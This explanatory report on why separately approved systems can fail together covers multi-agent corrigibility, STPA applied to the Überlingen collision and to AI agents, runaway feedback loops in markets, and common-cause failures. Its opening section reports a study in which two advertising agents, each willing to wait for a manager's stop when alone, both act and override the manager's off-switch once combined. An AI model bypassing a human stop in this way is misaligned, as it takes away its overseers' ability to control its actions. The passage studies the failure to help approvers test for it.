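In their worked example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop either. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes makes mistakes. Each agent expects its own campaign to make a profit of 0.48 if it runs alone and the other campaign to lose 0.48, and both estimates are very uncertain. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, with 40 per cent for the first and 60 per cent for the second. These are the payoffs that the first agent expects:

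| First agent's choice | Second is off | Second waits | Second acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 0.48 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| **Wait** | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| **Switch off** | 0 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

The test covers only the column where the second agent is off, and there waiting is narrowly best. In the other two columns, acting is best. If the first agent waits, the manager might run only the second agent's campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. Launching its own campaign takes budget away from that one. The second agent also does better by acting if the first one acts. The only stable outcome is for both to bypass the manager, although each would expect a better result if both waited.

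Agrawal and colleagues also find a condition under which corrigibility does compose. If the payoff from both actions is the sum of the separate payoffs, agents that wait when alone will also wait in a group of any size. The first agent's choice doesn't change the other agent's payoff, so that payoff has no effect on whether the first agent does better by acting or waiting.

A small departure from this can invalidate the result. With the uncertainty and the manager's error rate set as in the example, an agent waits if it expects its action to add between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 waits, so it passes the test. If running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15, its action adds 0.55 when the other agent acts, and it stops waiting.

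An earlier version of the paper has an example closer to a military crisis, in which two states' systems detect the same cyber threat. Agrawal and colleagues chose the payoffs for illustration. Each system gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best to wait if the other waits or is off, but to act if the other acts. Both waiting and both acting are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each system expects the other to do. Agrawal and colleagues count such a pair as failing because a bad stable outcome exists, even though a good one does too.

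The agents in the model choose at the same moment, cannot communicate and don't revise their beliefs. They can also override the manager's stop, though a control outside the agents could remove that option, just as a fixed cap limits an alert level. The paper presents the failure as the norm when payoffs don't add up, but leaves most of the supporting cases to a longer version. The practical lesson for an approver is to test each agent with its neighbour waiting and acting as well as switched off, which would have exposed the problem in both examples.

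### How much weight the proofs can bear

All the proofs about AI agents are existence proofs, which show that at least one failing combination exists. This refutes the claim that separate approval always makes a combination safe. Two of the papers are unreviewed, but that hardly matters here because the examples are short enough to check. However, existence proofs don't show how common such combinations are. Anderson also cites the off-switch result to support his view that such failures are common, but that view needs evidence from incidents or from experiments with groups of agents.

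*Safety is Non-Compositional* found joint dependencies in 42.6 per cent of 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks. For one benchmark, an automatic rule inferred the dependencies, with a manual check on a tenth of the records. The planned replication on two further benchmarks had no results yet. The figure suggests joint dependencies are common, but it doesn't measure danger, since a travel agent program that needs both a price and a visa check before it books a flight also has one.

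### Which properties compose, and what they cost

A guarantee about a system's own behaviour is safest when it doesn't depend on what neighbouring systems do. Adding a new neighbour can't undo it, because it already covers anything that neighbour might do. But such a guarantee makes the system less useful, as when B's cap prevents some responses that its owner might need.

When a quantity adds up across systems, limits on each system also limit the total. If a grid can withstand the sudden loss of 600 megawatts and has 60 load points, limiting each to a sudden drop of 10 megawatts protects it. Each limit has to be much stricter than it would be if only one load point could drop, and the guarantee ends when a sixty-first connects. The planner must also count any further loss that the first one causes, as the 2026 event in Virginia showed.

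Contracts with assumptions can be combined when they form a chain that starts from a system with no assumption. If they form a loop, the approver needs the step-by-step argument, which requires a safe start and freedom from errors, or has to break the loop with something like a cap. Someone then has to keep the contracts up to date, because a software update can change a guarantee that three other systems depend on.

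If none of this works, people can still check the combination as a whole, which can be quick when they know all the rules. Given a complete list of capabilities and dependencies, the algorithm in *Safety is Non-Compositional* finds everything a group of agents can reach, in time proportional to the size of the list. Completing the list is the hard part, because surprises would come from dependencies nobody knew about.

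Checking behaviour step by step takes much more computation. *Pandora's Toolbox* shows that such a check always finishes if each agent has limited memory and each of its steps takes limited time, because the group must eventually stop or repeat itself. But for an agent that remembers only four numbers, each between 0 and 7, the preprint's formula allows for up to 10,000 memory states. For two such agents the limit is 100 million combined states, and for five it is 10<sup>20</sup>. The preprint also constructs groups in which each agent is simple enough to check completely, yet no known method can check every such group quickly.

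These are worst cases, and the preprint acknowledges that people may be able to build safe agents. Designers can also make the check easier by limiting agents to a few fixed types of message and a small memory of one another, which leaves far fewer combined states to examine. An approver who wants evidence about the whole system should ask for these restrictions during design, since they are difficult to add once the agents are exchanging free text.

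## Mapping how the systems act on one another

The engineer Nancy Leveson, one of Perrow's critics, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which can help an approver identify which other systems could violate the assumptions in a test report. Analysts using STPA look for unsafe commands as well as broken parts, so they can find ways an accident could happen even when every part works.

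Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to those losses in the worst conditions.
2. Draw a map of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to keep it up for too long or not long enough.
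4. Write scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could come about, and how a safe command could fail to take effect.

The mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, is a good case for trying the steps, because two safeguards gave one crew opposite orders.

### The last fifty seconds

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 with a crew of two was carrying freight to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at right angles.

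One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks other aircraft through their radio transponders. TCAS first issues a traffic warning. If the danger continues, it issues an advisory to climb or descend, and the units on the two aircraft coordinate so that the crews receive opposite advisories. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed what happened in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

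| Time (UTC) | Event | Nautical miles apart |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS traffic warning in both cockpits | 9.9 |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet | 8.5 |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advisories: Tupolev to climb, Boeing to descend. Both start to descend | 7.1 |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order, and the Tupolev acknowledges it | 5.7 |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advisory: Boeing to descend faster | 4.3 |
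| 21:35:19 | Boeing reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear | 2.5 |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advisory: Tupolev to climb faster | 1.5 |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | 0 |

When the Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advisory to climb, the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Either safeguard alone could probably have prevented the collision. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. The controller's order would probably have worked too if the Boeing had stayed level, since the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they met. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

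### The map

The losses in this case are lives and aircraft, and the hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that aircraft must keep that separation. Leveson and Thomas add another constraint, that if aircraft do get too close, something must detect the violation and prevent a collision. Air traffic control's main job is to keep aircraft apart, and TCAS is a backup. At Überlingen, however, the controller acted so late that his order came only seven seconds before the TCAS advisories.

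The map can be a diagram or a table:

| Who or what gives the command | To whom | Command | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | Both crews | Change height or direction | Radar picture, renewed every 12 seconds, and radio reports |
| TCAS unit on each aircraft | Its own crew | Climb, descend or change the rate | Position and height of the other aircraft, with the time to the closest point recalculated every second |
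| Each crew | Its own aircraft | Move the controls | Instruments and the view outside |

Two rows show the Tupolev crew receiving orders to climb or descend, and neither source of those orders received the other's. The TCAS equipment had a link that could automatically send its advisories to the ground, but nobody had activated it. Leveson and Thomas list this pattern, in which two sources can give conflicting commands and neither can detect the conflict, among the flaws that may become obvious as soon as someone draws the map.

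### Commands that could be unsafe

An order to descend is harmless in most situations, so the analyst has to state when it is unsafe. The table covers three of the commands in the map, with the events at Überlingen in bold.

| Command | Missing | Wrongly given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Controller orders Tupolev to descend** | Gives no order while the aircraft converge at the same height | **Orders descent while TCAS advises a climb** | **Gives the order too late to ensure the required separation** | Doesn't apply to a single order |
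| **TCAS advises Boeing to descend** | Issues no advisory before a collision | Advises descent towards an aircraft below | Issues the advisory too late for the crew to act | **Keeps advising descent while the other aircraft also descends** |
| **Tupolev crew climbs** | **Doesn't climb when TCAS advises it** | Climbs when TCAS advises descent | Starts more than five seconds after the advisory | Stops before the aircraft are clear of each other |

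Analysts include an unsafe command even if a safeguard should catch it, because the safeguard may not work. They then turn each entry into a constraint on whoever gives the command. For example, one entry in the controller's row becomes "the controller must not order a crew to move against its TCAS advisory". The Zurich controller had no reliable way to obey that constraint, because he couldn't see the advisories.

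### Why the controller acted late and repeated the order

The last step is to explain the entries. Leveson and Thomas trace unsafe commands to four sources: a failure of the person or system giving the command, a bad decision rule, an unsafe order from elsewhere, and a wrong picture of the situation. In Zurich, the unsafe commands came mostly from a wrong picture of the situation.

Technicians were working on the control centre's systems that night. The controller's radar display was in a fallback mode without its visual conflict warning, and the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off. A second controller had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years, leaving the first to cover two workstations and two radio frequencies. He was also handling a delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen and tried seven times to telephone the airport on a faulty backup line.

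Controllers in Karlsruhe got a conflict warning about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. In theory they could have warned the crews on the emergency frequency, but a rule that normally keeps two controllers from giving conflicting orders required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller. Because they couldn't reach that controller, the rule kept them from warning the crews. Zurich's own computer sounded an alarm at 21:35:00, when the aircraft were already descending, but nobody in the room heard it.

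The controller repeated the order before either crew had reported acting on a TCAS advisory, and the rules told controllers not to contradict an advisory only after such a report. The Boeing's crew could not report until 23 seconds after its advisory because the radio channel was busy. Faster reporting would not have revealed the Tupolev's advisory, because crews had to report only when they departed from the controller's instructions, and the Tupolev's crew was obeying them.

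The TCAS software could reverse its advisories during an encounter, but it didn't do so while both aircraft were descending. A reversal would have directed the Boeing's crew to climb. Eurocontrol found that a modified version of the software, which existed before the accident, would have reversed the advisories. That would have kept the aircraft far enough apart if the crew had responded.

### Whom should the crew obey?

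The written rules were unclear about whether the Tupolev's crew should follow the controller or the TCAS advisory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, told pilots in one document to avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. In another, it described advisories as an aid to pilots, who kept full authority to choose. The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but it also ranked keeping a lookout and carrying out the controller's instructions as the most important protection, with TCAS as an additional instrument. The BFU judged the rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted ICAO's rules differently.

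Yet some regulators had foreseen this conflict. In October 1998, Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities published guidance that a pilot who receives conflicting instructions should follow TCAS. An STPA study before the accident might therefore have found nothing that specialists didn't already know, but there was still no single rule that every crew had learned.

The rule also had to be the right one. If every crew had followed the controller whenever the controller and TCAS conflicted, both aircraft would still have descended, the Tupolev on the controller's order and the Boeing on its TCAS advisory, because the controller had given the Boeing no order. Giving TCAS priority avoids this because it sends the two aircraft matched advisories. The drawback is that TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so a controller may sometimes know about a danger that TCAS has missed.

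Two safeguards that share a task can be less safe together than either would be alone if people follow part of each plan. An approver who finds that two sources can give orders to the same person or machine should check every combination of orders being followed or ignored, including the case in which only one party receives an order.

### What the investigators recommended

The BFU recommended that ICAO start developing a way to send TCAS advisories to controllers automatically. *Sky-crashGuide report released* (2004), a thread on a pilots' forum, reproduces the text. FlightGlobal reported that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

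Such a link couldn't have prevented the controller's first order, which he began seven seconds before the advisories. It might have prevented the second, which came seven seconds after them, but only if the information reached him quickly. The Zurich system renewed its radar picture every 12 seconds, so information sent with that picture could have arrived too late. The link would fill the gap in the map, but a crew with two opposite orders would still need a rule for which one to follow.

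### Methods that start from broken parts

Engineers have older methods for finding dangers in advance. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the parts of a system, ask how each could fail and work out what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident, such as a collision, and work back to the failures that could cause it, joining them with AND where several must happen together and OR where any one is enough.

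Either method would have helped identify many of the problems at Überlingen. An FMEA of the control centre should cover the lost telephone lines, the missing visual warning and the faulty backup line. A fault tree might show a collision as requiring two aircraft on crossing paths AND a failure by the controller AND a failure by TCAS. But TCAS worked as designed, and the controller did eventually act. His late action helped to defeat TCAS, whereas the tree shows the two as separate barriers. A good analyst could add a branch for opposite orders, but the method doesn't prompt analysts to look for one.

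Leveson and Thomas give a less tragic example from the ferries of Washington state. A car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The devices disabled the cars on a moving ferry, and the service stopped until tow trucks could clear the decks. The devices and the ferries all worked, so a search for broken parts would have found nothing.

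Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, distinguish the methods by the scenarios they cover. FMEA covers scenarios in which something is unreliable, whether or not it is dangerous. Fault trees cover scenarios that are both unreliable and unsafe. STPA covers these too, as well as scenarios in which everything is reliable but the result is still unsafe.

STPA doesn't produce probabilities, which an approver may need when choosing between two imperfect designs. Leveson and Thomas note that its map also doesn't usually capture purely physical relations, such as how close two components are or how a fire spreads. This matters when systems affect one another without sending commands. In Virginia, the line controls affected the data centres only through the voltage. An analyst could draw both as acting on a shared grid, with voltage as feedback, but would have to think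 of including that connection.

### How good are the results?

Leveson and Thomas write that in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every cause that the older methods found and many more, often involving software, at much lower cost. In some cases the analysts hadn't been told about a real accident, and only STPA found its cause. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. A longer list of causes isn't necessarily better either, since an approver with 400 scenarios may miss the one that matters. The blind tests on real accidents are more convincing, and they would be worth repeating with analysts who have no stake in the result.

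The method also leaves a lot to the analyst. Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds of unsafe command as provably complete, but this guarantees only that every unsafe command fits one of the four, and the analyst still has to think of the situation that makes it unsafe. Writing scenarios seems to be the hardest part. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

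The choice of what to put on the map may matter even more. ICAO's procedures required air traffic services to disregard TCAS when keeping aircraft apart. This was sensible, because a controller shouldn't take risks in the hope that TCAS will prevent a collision. But an analyst who also excluded TCAS from the map would have left out the source of the conflicting order. Analysts can disagree about what to include even after an accident. *Final Report*, a re-analysis on the University of Glasgow's website, deliberately extended the scope of the BFU's original investigation.

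An approver can reduce this dependence by having two teams draw the map separately and comparing the results. Each team should include people who operate the different systems. A Zurich controller and a Tupolev pilot might have discovered within minutes that they disagreed about who was in charge.

### Applying STPA to AI

Researchers have recently begun to use the method on advanced AI models. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, observes that the leading AI companies have all published safety frameworks but don't describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards. He applied STPA to a published outline of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The analysis produced a list of unsafe commands and identified causes that less structured methods may miss. Mylius recommends using STPA to complement the companies'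 existing tests or to check what those tests cover.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to the risk of people losing control of an AI system. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This aim is sensible, and the next step in STPA is to ask how the people in charge would know whether it is being met. If they measure a model's capabilities only before release, and users later give it new tools, their picture may be as out of date as the one in Zurich.

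That constraint concerns one model and its overseers, but the map becomes more useful when several AI agents can act on the same thing. An analyst can't look up a language model's decision rule in a manual, so it's hard to list everything that could lead to a bad command. But the analyst can usually list the possible commands, because people decide which tools each agent may use.

Suppose a company has one agent that restarts any server that stops responding, and a second that guards against intruders by cutting off any server that restarts without warning. Each is useful alone. But when a server crashes, the first agent restarts it and the second cuts it off. The server then stops responding, so the first agent restarts it again, and the two could repeat this cycle until someone noticed. The "wrongly given" column for the first agent should therefore include restarting a server that the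 second has cut off. The map shows that the first agent receives no information about which servers those are. The company could prevent the cycle with a shared record of which servers are cut off and a rule that only a person may restart them.

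## Finding feedback loops between automated systems

The two server agents form a feedback loop because each reacts to what the other does. Their loop only repeats itself, but in other loops the disturbance grows with each cycle. Those loops are the most important for an approver to find.

### A textbook priced at $23 million

In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen worked out why by watching the prices change, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

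Both sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were evidently using pricing programs. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper, while bordeebook had none and needed enough margin to buy one if an order came in.

Each round therefore multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, and they doubled roughly every three days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Under the old rules, the higher price would have taken 51 days to climb back to its peak.

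Neither rule is absurd by itself. If a rival's price never changes, either program sets one price and keeps it, so both would have passed the kind of test that the two states ran on their alert systems. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, prices would have fallen by about a third of a per cent each round.

### When a disturbance grows

Loop gain is the product of the factors around the loop. With a gain of *g*, a disturbance of size *d* becomes *gd* after one trip and *g*²*d* after two. The disturbance dies out if *g* is below one, grows if *g* is above one, and persists if *g* is exactly one, as the false alarm did when the two alert systems copied each other.

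A gain below one can still do damage. With a gain of *g*, an original disturbance *d* and all the later ones it causes add up to *d*/(1 − *g*), which is 1.25 times the original for a gain of 0.2, twice for 0.5 and ten times for 0.9. In Virginia in 2026, the loss of 2,970 megawatts of demand led to the loss of another 1,099, a factor of about 0.37. The second loss was smaller than the first but still close to the output of a large power station.

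The gains of systems in a chain multiply, but those of systems responding side by side add up. Suppose a fund sells shares whenever prices fall, and its sales push prices down by a further 0.1 per cent for every 1 per cent fall. Its gain is 0.1, and hardly anyone would notice the effect. Twelve such funds have a combined gain of 1.2. Even a careful test of one fund can't reveal how many others follow the same rule.

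### Delay and stress

A loop runs faster when its systems react with less delay. The booksellers' programs reacted once a day, so the price took weeks to climb and a biologist was able to follow it. If the programs had reacted once a second, the price would have gone from $135 to $23.7 million in under a minute.

Delay can also make a stabilising loop unstable. In this example, a small grid has a sudden surplus of 100 megawatts. In each round, a battery raises its charging by 60 per cent of the surplus it measures, or lowers it by 60 per cent of the shortage. The table shows the surplus after each round, with shortages as negative numbers. An old reading is one round out of date.

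| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One battery, current readings** | 100 | 40 | 16 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **One battery, old readings** | 100 | 100 | 40 | −20 | −44 | −32 | −6 |
| **Two batteries, current readings** | 100 | −20 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Two batteries, old readings** | 100 | 100 | −20 | −140 | −116 | 52 | 191 |

One battery can stabilise the grid with either current or delayed readings, so each would pass a test on its own. Two batteries together also stabilise it quickly if their readings are current. If the readings are delayed, both batteries keep correcting a surplus they have already removed, and their swings grow by an average of about 10 per cent each round.

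Gains can also rise under stress. In a market, the gain depends on how far a sale moves the price and how much more selling that move sets off. Suppose selling $10 million of shares lowers the price by 1 per cent, and each 1 per cent fall makes other programs sell $4 million. The gain is 0.4. If buyers leave and the same $10 million sale lowers the price by 3 per cent, the same programs, unchanged, sell $12 million, and the gain rises to 1.2.

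### Portfolio insurance in 1987

Many large investors in the 1980s used portfolio insurance, a rule much like that of the twelve funds. As the market fell, a fund using it sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, to limit its losses. These sales lowered the price of the futures. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, then bought the cheap futures and sold the shares in the index. That lowered share prices, so the funds sold more futures.

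On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential task force later documented how many futures and shares portfolio insurers had sold. Eight days after the crash, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, ordered a study of the role of index futures (CFTC, 1988). Markets abroad with little portfolio insurance also fell steeply, so the loop probably deepened the crash without being its only cause.

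### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash of May 6, 2010, and most of the recovery took little more than half an hour. The main official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its chronology at length in *The Flash Crash* (2017).

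The crash began in the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically and only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The market was already volatile that afternoon, and buyers were becoming scarcer, when a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 contracts, each worth about $50,000, to hedge shares it owned. Its target was to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

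| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts to sell contracts worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 | It has sold about 35,000, worth $1.9 billion. Waiting buy orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the level that morning. An automatic safeguard pauses the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
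| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back at its earlier price |

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, were among the first to buy from the fund. They don't hold large positions for long, so they soon sold the contracts on, often to one another. According to the CFTC and SEC, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the pause but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

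This reselling counted as volume, and the fund's program sold more when volume rose. Whoever set it up presumably assumed that heavy trading meant many willing buyers, which is usually true. The gain of this loop is 0.09 times the number of trades that each contract sold by the program sets off within the minute, so it exceeds one only if each contract changes hands more than 11 times in that minute. Because that is a lot of reselling, the loop may never have run away on volume alone. But it sped up the selling while another loop was increasing each sale's effect on the price. In that second loop, falling prices drove buyers out, and with fewer buyers prices fell further.

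The five-second pause seems to have broken the loop in the futures market. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares, partly through arbitrageurs who bought E-minis and sold shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had programs that paused automatically after a sharp price move, in case the data were wrong or the firm was taking on too much risk. Their staff then had to decide whether to resume trading, and some traded less or withdrew, which left the other firms with fewer buyers.

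Many private investors had also left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. With the usual buyers gone, some sales went through against placeholder bids, which firms post at prices such as one cent when they must quote a price but don't want to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

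Accenture's share price fell to one cent more than two minutes after the futures began to recover. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, points out that the New York Stock Exchange had used its own safeguard to slow trading in three falling stocks, including Accenture. Orders then went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers and no matching safeguard. CME Group had an interest in showing that the worst prices occurred outside its market, but the timing supports that claim.

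### Disputes about the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues had access to confidential records that identified the accounts behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They compared changes in traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second. The relationship changed significantly during the crash for slower market makers, but they found no significant change for high-frequency traders while prices were falling.

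That result shows that the high-frequency traders did not panic, but their normal behaviour was poorly suited to the situation. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts net on any of the four days, and the fund wanted to sell 75,000. High-frequency traders also tended to take the last buy orders at a given price just before the price fell. On the three days before the crash, they made about 34 per cent of all sales that filled waiting buy orders, but 55 per cent of those in the last 100 contracts before a price fall. They did much the same on 6 May. A firm could therefore have truthfully shown an approver that its program had behaved during the crash as it had all week.

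The joint report relied partly on an early version of this analysis, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, so the agreement between the two accounts is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

Other researchers dispute the role of the fund's order. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data company Nanex argued that the program only submitted offers that waited for a buyer, never orders for immediate sale. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half its orders waited for a buyer and half were for immediate sale. The program also kept selling for several minutes while prices rose, so the order can't explain the fall unless we also consider the state of the market.

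The US government later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His orders may have been illegal, but they are unlikely to have caused the crash, because the fund's sale and the market conditions at the time are enough to explain the data.

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue instead that arbitrage between markets broke down, which left a large seller dependent on the buyers in one of them. Prices for the same share had drifted apart across venues just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, since the same loss of buyers could have caused both the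 drift and the crash. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, also finds that splitting trading among many venues helps explain the extreme prices.

Safeguards may have weakened these links. Slides that the SEC (2010) presented later that month list "declarations of self help" among the afternoon's events. An exchange makes such a declaration when it stops sending orders to another exchange that seems to be malfunctioning. This protects its customers from the malfunction but also cuts them off from any buyers on the other exchange.

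Most of these explanations are compatible. The fund's order may explain why the crash happened when it did, while the loss of buyers and the broken links help explain why it was so severe. An approver can't foresee which order will set off a crisis, so the evidence on severity is more useful.

### Crypto liquidations in October 2025

Cryptocurrency traders often borrow heavily to trade perpetual futures, which are futures contracts with no expiry date. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that a trader with $1,000 supporting a $10,000 position, for example, can lose the whole stake if the price falls by about 10 per cent. To stay solvent, exchanges automatically close, or liquidate, such positions. The forced sales can lower the price further and trigger more liquidations.

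On 10 October 2025, the US government unexpectedly announced tariffs on Chinese imports. Liquidations over the next 24 hours exceeded $19 billion, a record according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). One exchange, Hyperliquid, also used auto-deleveraging, in which an exchange closes winning traders' positions to cover losses it can't cover any other way. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that Hyperliquid closed $2.047 billion of positions this way that day, mostly within about five minutes.

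This looks like a loop with a gain well above one. But Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, estimates the gain on Hyperliquid at only 0.1 to 0.2. Hyperliquid publishes every forced trade, so the preprint could measure both factors in the formula:

> Gain = (relative price change per dollar sold) × (dollars of forced sales per unit of relative price change).

At that gain, the feedback would have increased the initial selling by no more than a quarter. The first factor did rise in the crash, as each sale moved the price several times as much as before. But Hyperliquid's backstop took over 63 per cent of the forced sales outside the open market, where they didn't push the price down further. Garcia Seuma attributes the severity of the crash to the size of the shock, the number of vulnerable positions in its path and the withdrawal of buyers.

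The preprint has a single author, and its direct measurement covers one event on one exchange. If forced sales on Hyperliquid lowered prices on other exchanges and caused liquidations there, which then lowered prices on Hyperliquid, the estimate would leave out that part of the loop, and the gain for the whole market could have been higher. Even so, the case is a reason not to infer a runaway loop from the size of a crash, since one large shock can force many sales at once.

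### Looking for loops before a crisis

An assessor can start with the map of commands and information, add shared quantities such as price, voltage and trading volume, and trace every path that leads back to where it began. It helps to check whether a system's own actions can change each number it reads. The mutual fund's program affected the trading volume it measured, because that volume included its own sales and the reselling that followed.

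The next step is to estimate the gain of each link, often without running the systems together. The tester changes one system's input slightly and records how much its output changes. If the rival's price goes up by $1, profnath's program raises its own by $0.9983 and bordeebook's raises its own by about $1.27. The product of these two gains is above one, so a tester could have predicted the spiral from separate tests.

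Tests that change the inputs only slightly can miss a threshold. A tester who subjected a Virginia data centre to only two voltage dips would have found no lasting effect. The assessor should therefore change the inputs as much as a crisis might, and repeat the measurements with few buyers, outdated readings and several neighbouring systems already in their emergency modes. Where many systems follow the same rule, the assessor has to add their gains together.

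Getting the data may be harder than doing the calculation. The CME publishes prices and quantities but not traders' identities, which is why Kirilenko and colleagues needed the regulator's records. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), an earlier paper by Garcia Seuma, notes that the exchange Binance no longer publishes its records of individual liquidations. An approver who oversees one firm can measure how that firm's program responds, but needs an exchange or regulator to supply data on the other firms. Without that data, the approver has to assume a cautiously high figure for them.

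Statistical warning signs are a poor substitute for finding the feedback loops. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a study by David Easley and others that found unusual patterns of orders in the hours before the 2010 crash. But a sign found after one crash may not appear before the next. When Garcia Seuma tested several such signs on seven crypto crashes, none worked for all seven.

Even the gain estimated beforehand did not predict how much a disturbance would grow in those crypto markets. If the simple loop model were right, plotting actual against predicted amplification on suitable scales would give a slope of 1. Garcia Seuma's two main estimates of the slope were −0.24 and −0.15, and the uncertainty range for both excluded 1. One reason is that the two factors in the formula tended to move in opposite directions, so their product changed less than either did.

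Estimates of gain are therefore more useful for deciding which loops to weaken than for forecasting losses. If the gain could plausibly approach one in a crisis, the approver can ask the owner to slow a system's reactions, limit its output or make it respond to a different number. Some of these changes work even when nobody knows the gain. For example, a fixed limit on contracts per minute would have stopped the mutual fund's program from selling ever faster as volume rose.

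## Estimating the chance that safeguards fail together

An approver who finds a dangerous feedback loop may ask for a limit to contain it and a second safeguard in case the limit fails. The second safeguard adds less protection if both often fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

If two safeguards each miss 1 dangerous case in 1,000 and fail independently, both miss the same case once in a million cases. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from something that disables both, such as a faulty shared sensor, they fail together about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often.

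### The beta-factor model

This calculation uses the beta-factor model, which splits each safeguard's failure probability, *p*, into a shared part and an individual part. Beta (β) is the fraction of failures that have a common cause. For two safeguards:

> Chance that both fail ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The table gives the results when *p* is 1 in 1,000:

| β | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
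|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **0.01** | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| **0.1** | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **0.5** | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

If β is 0.1, adding a third safeguard reduces joint failures by less than 1 per cent, while halving β nearly halves them. This calculation somewhat underestimates the benefit of a third safeguard, because in the model a shared cause always disables every safeguard, and in practice some causes disable only two.

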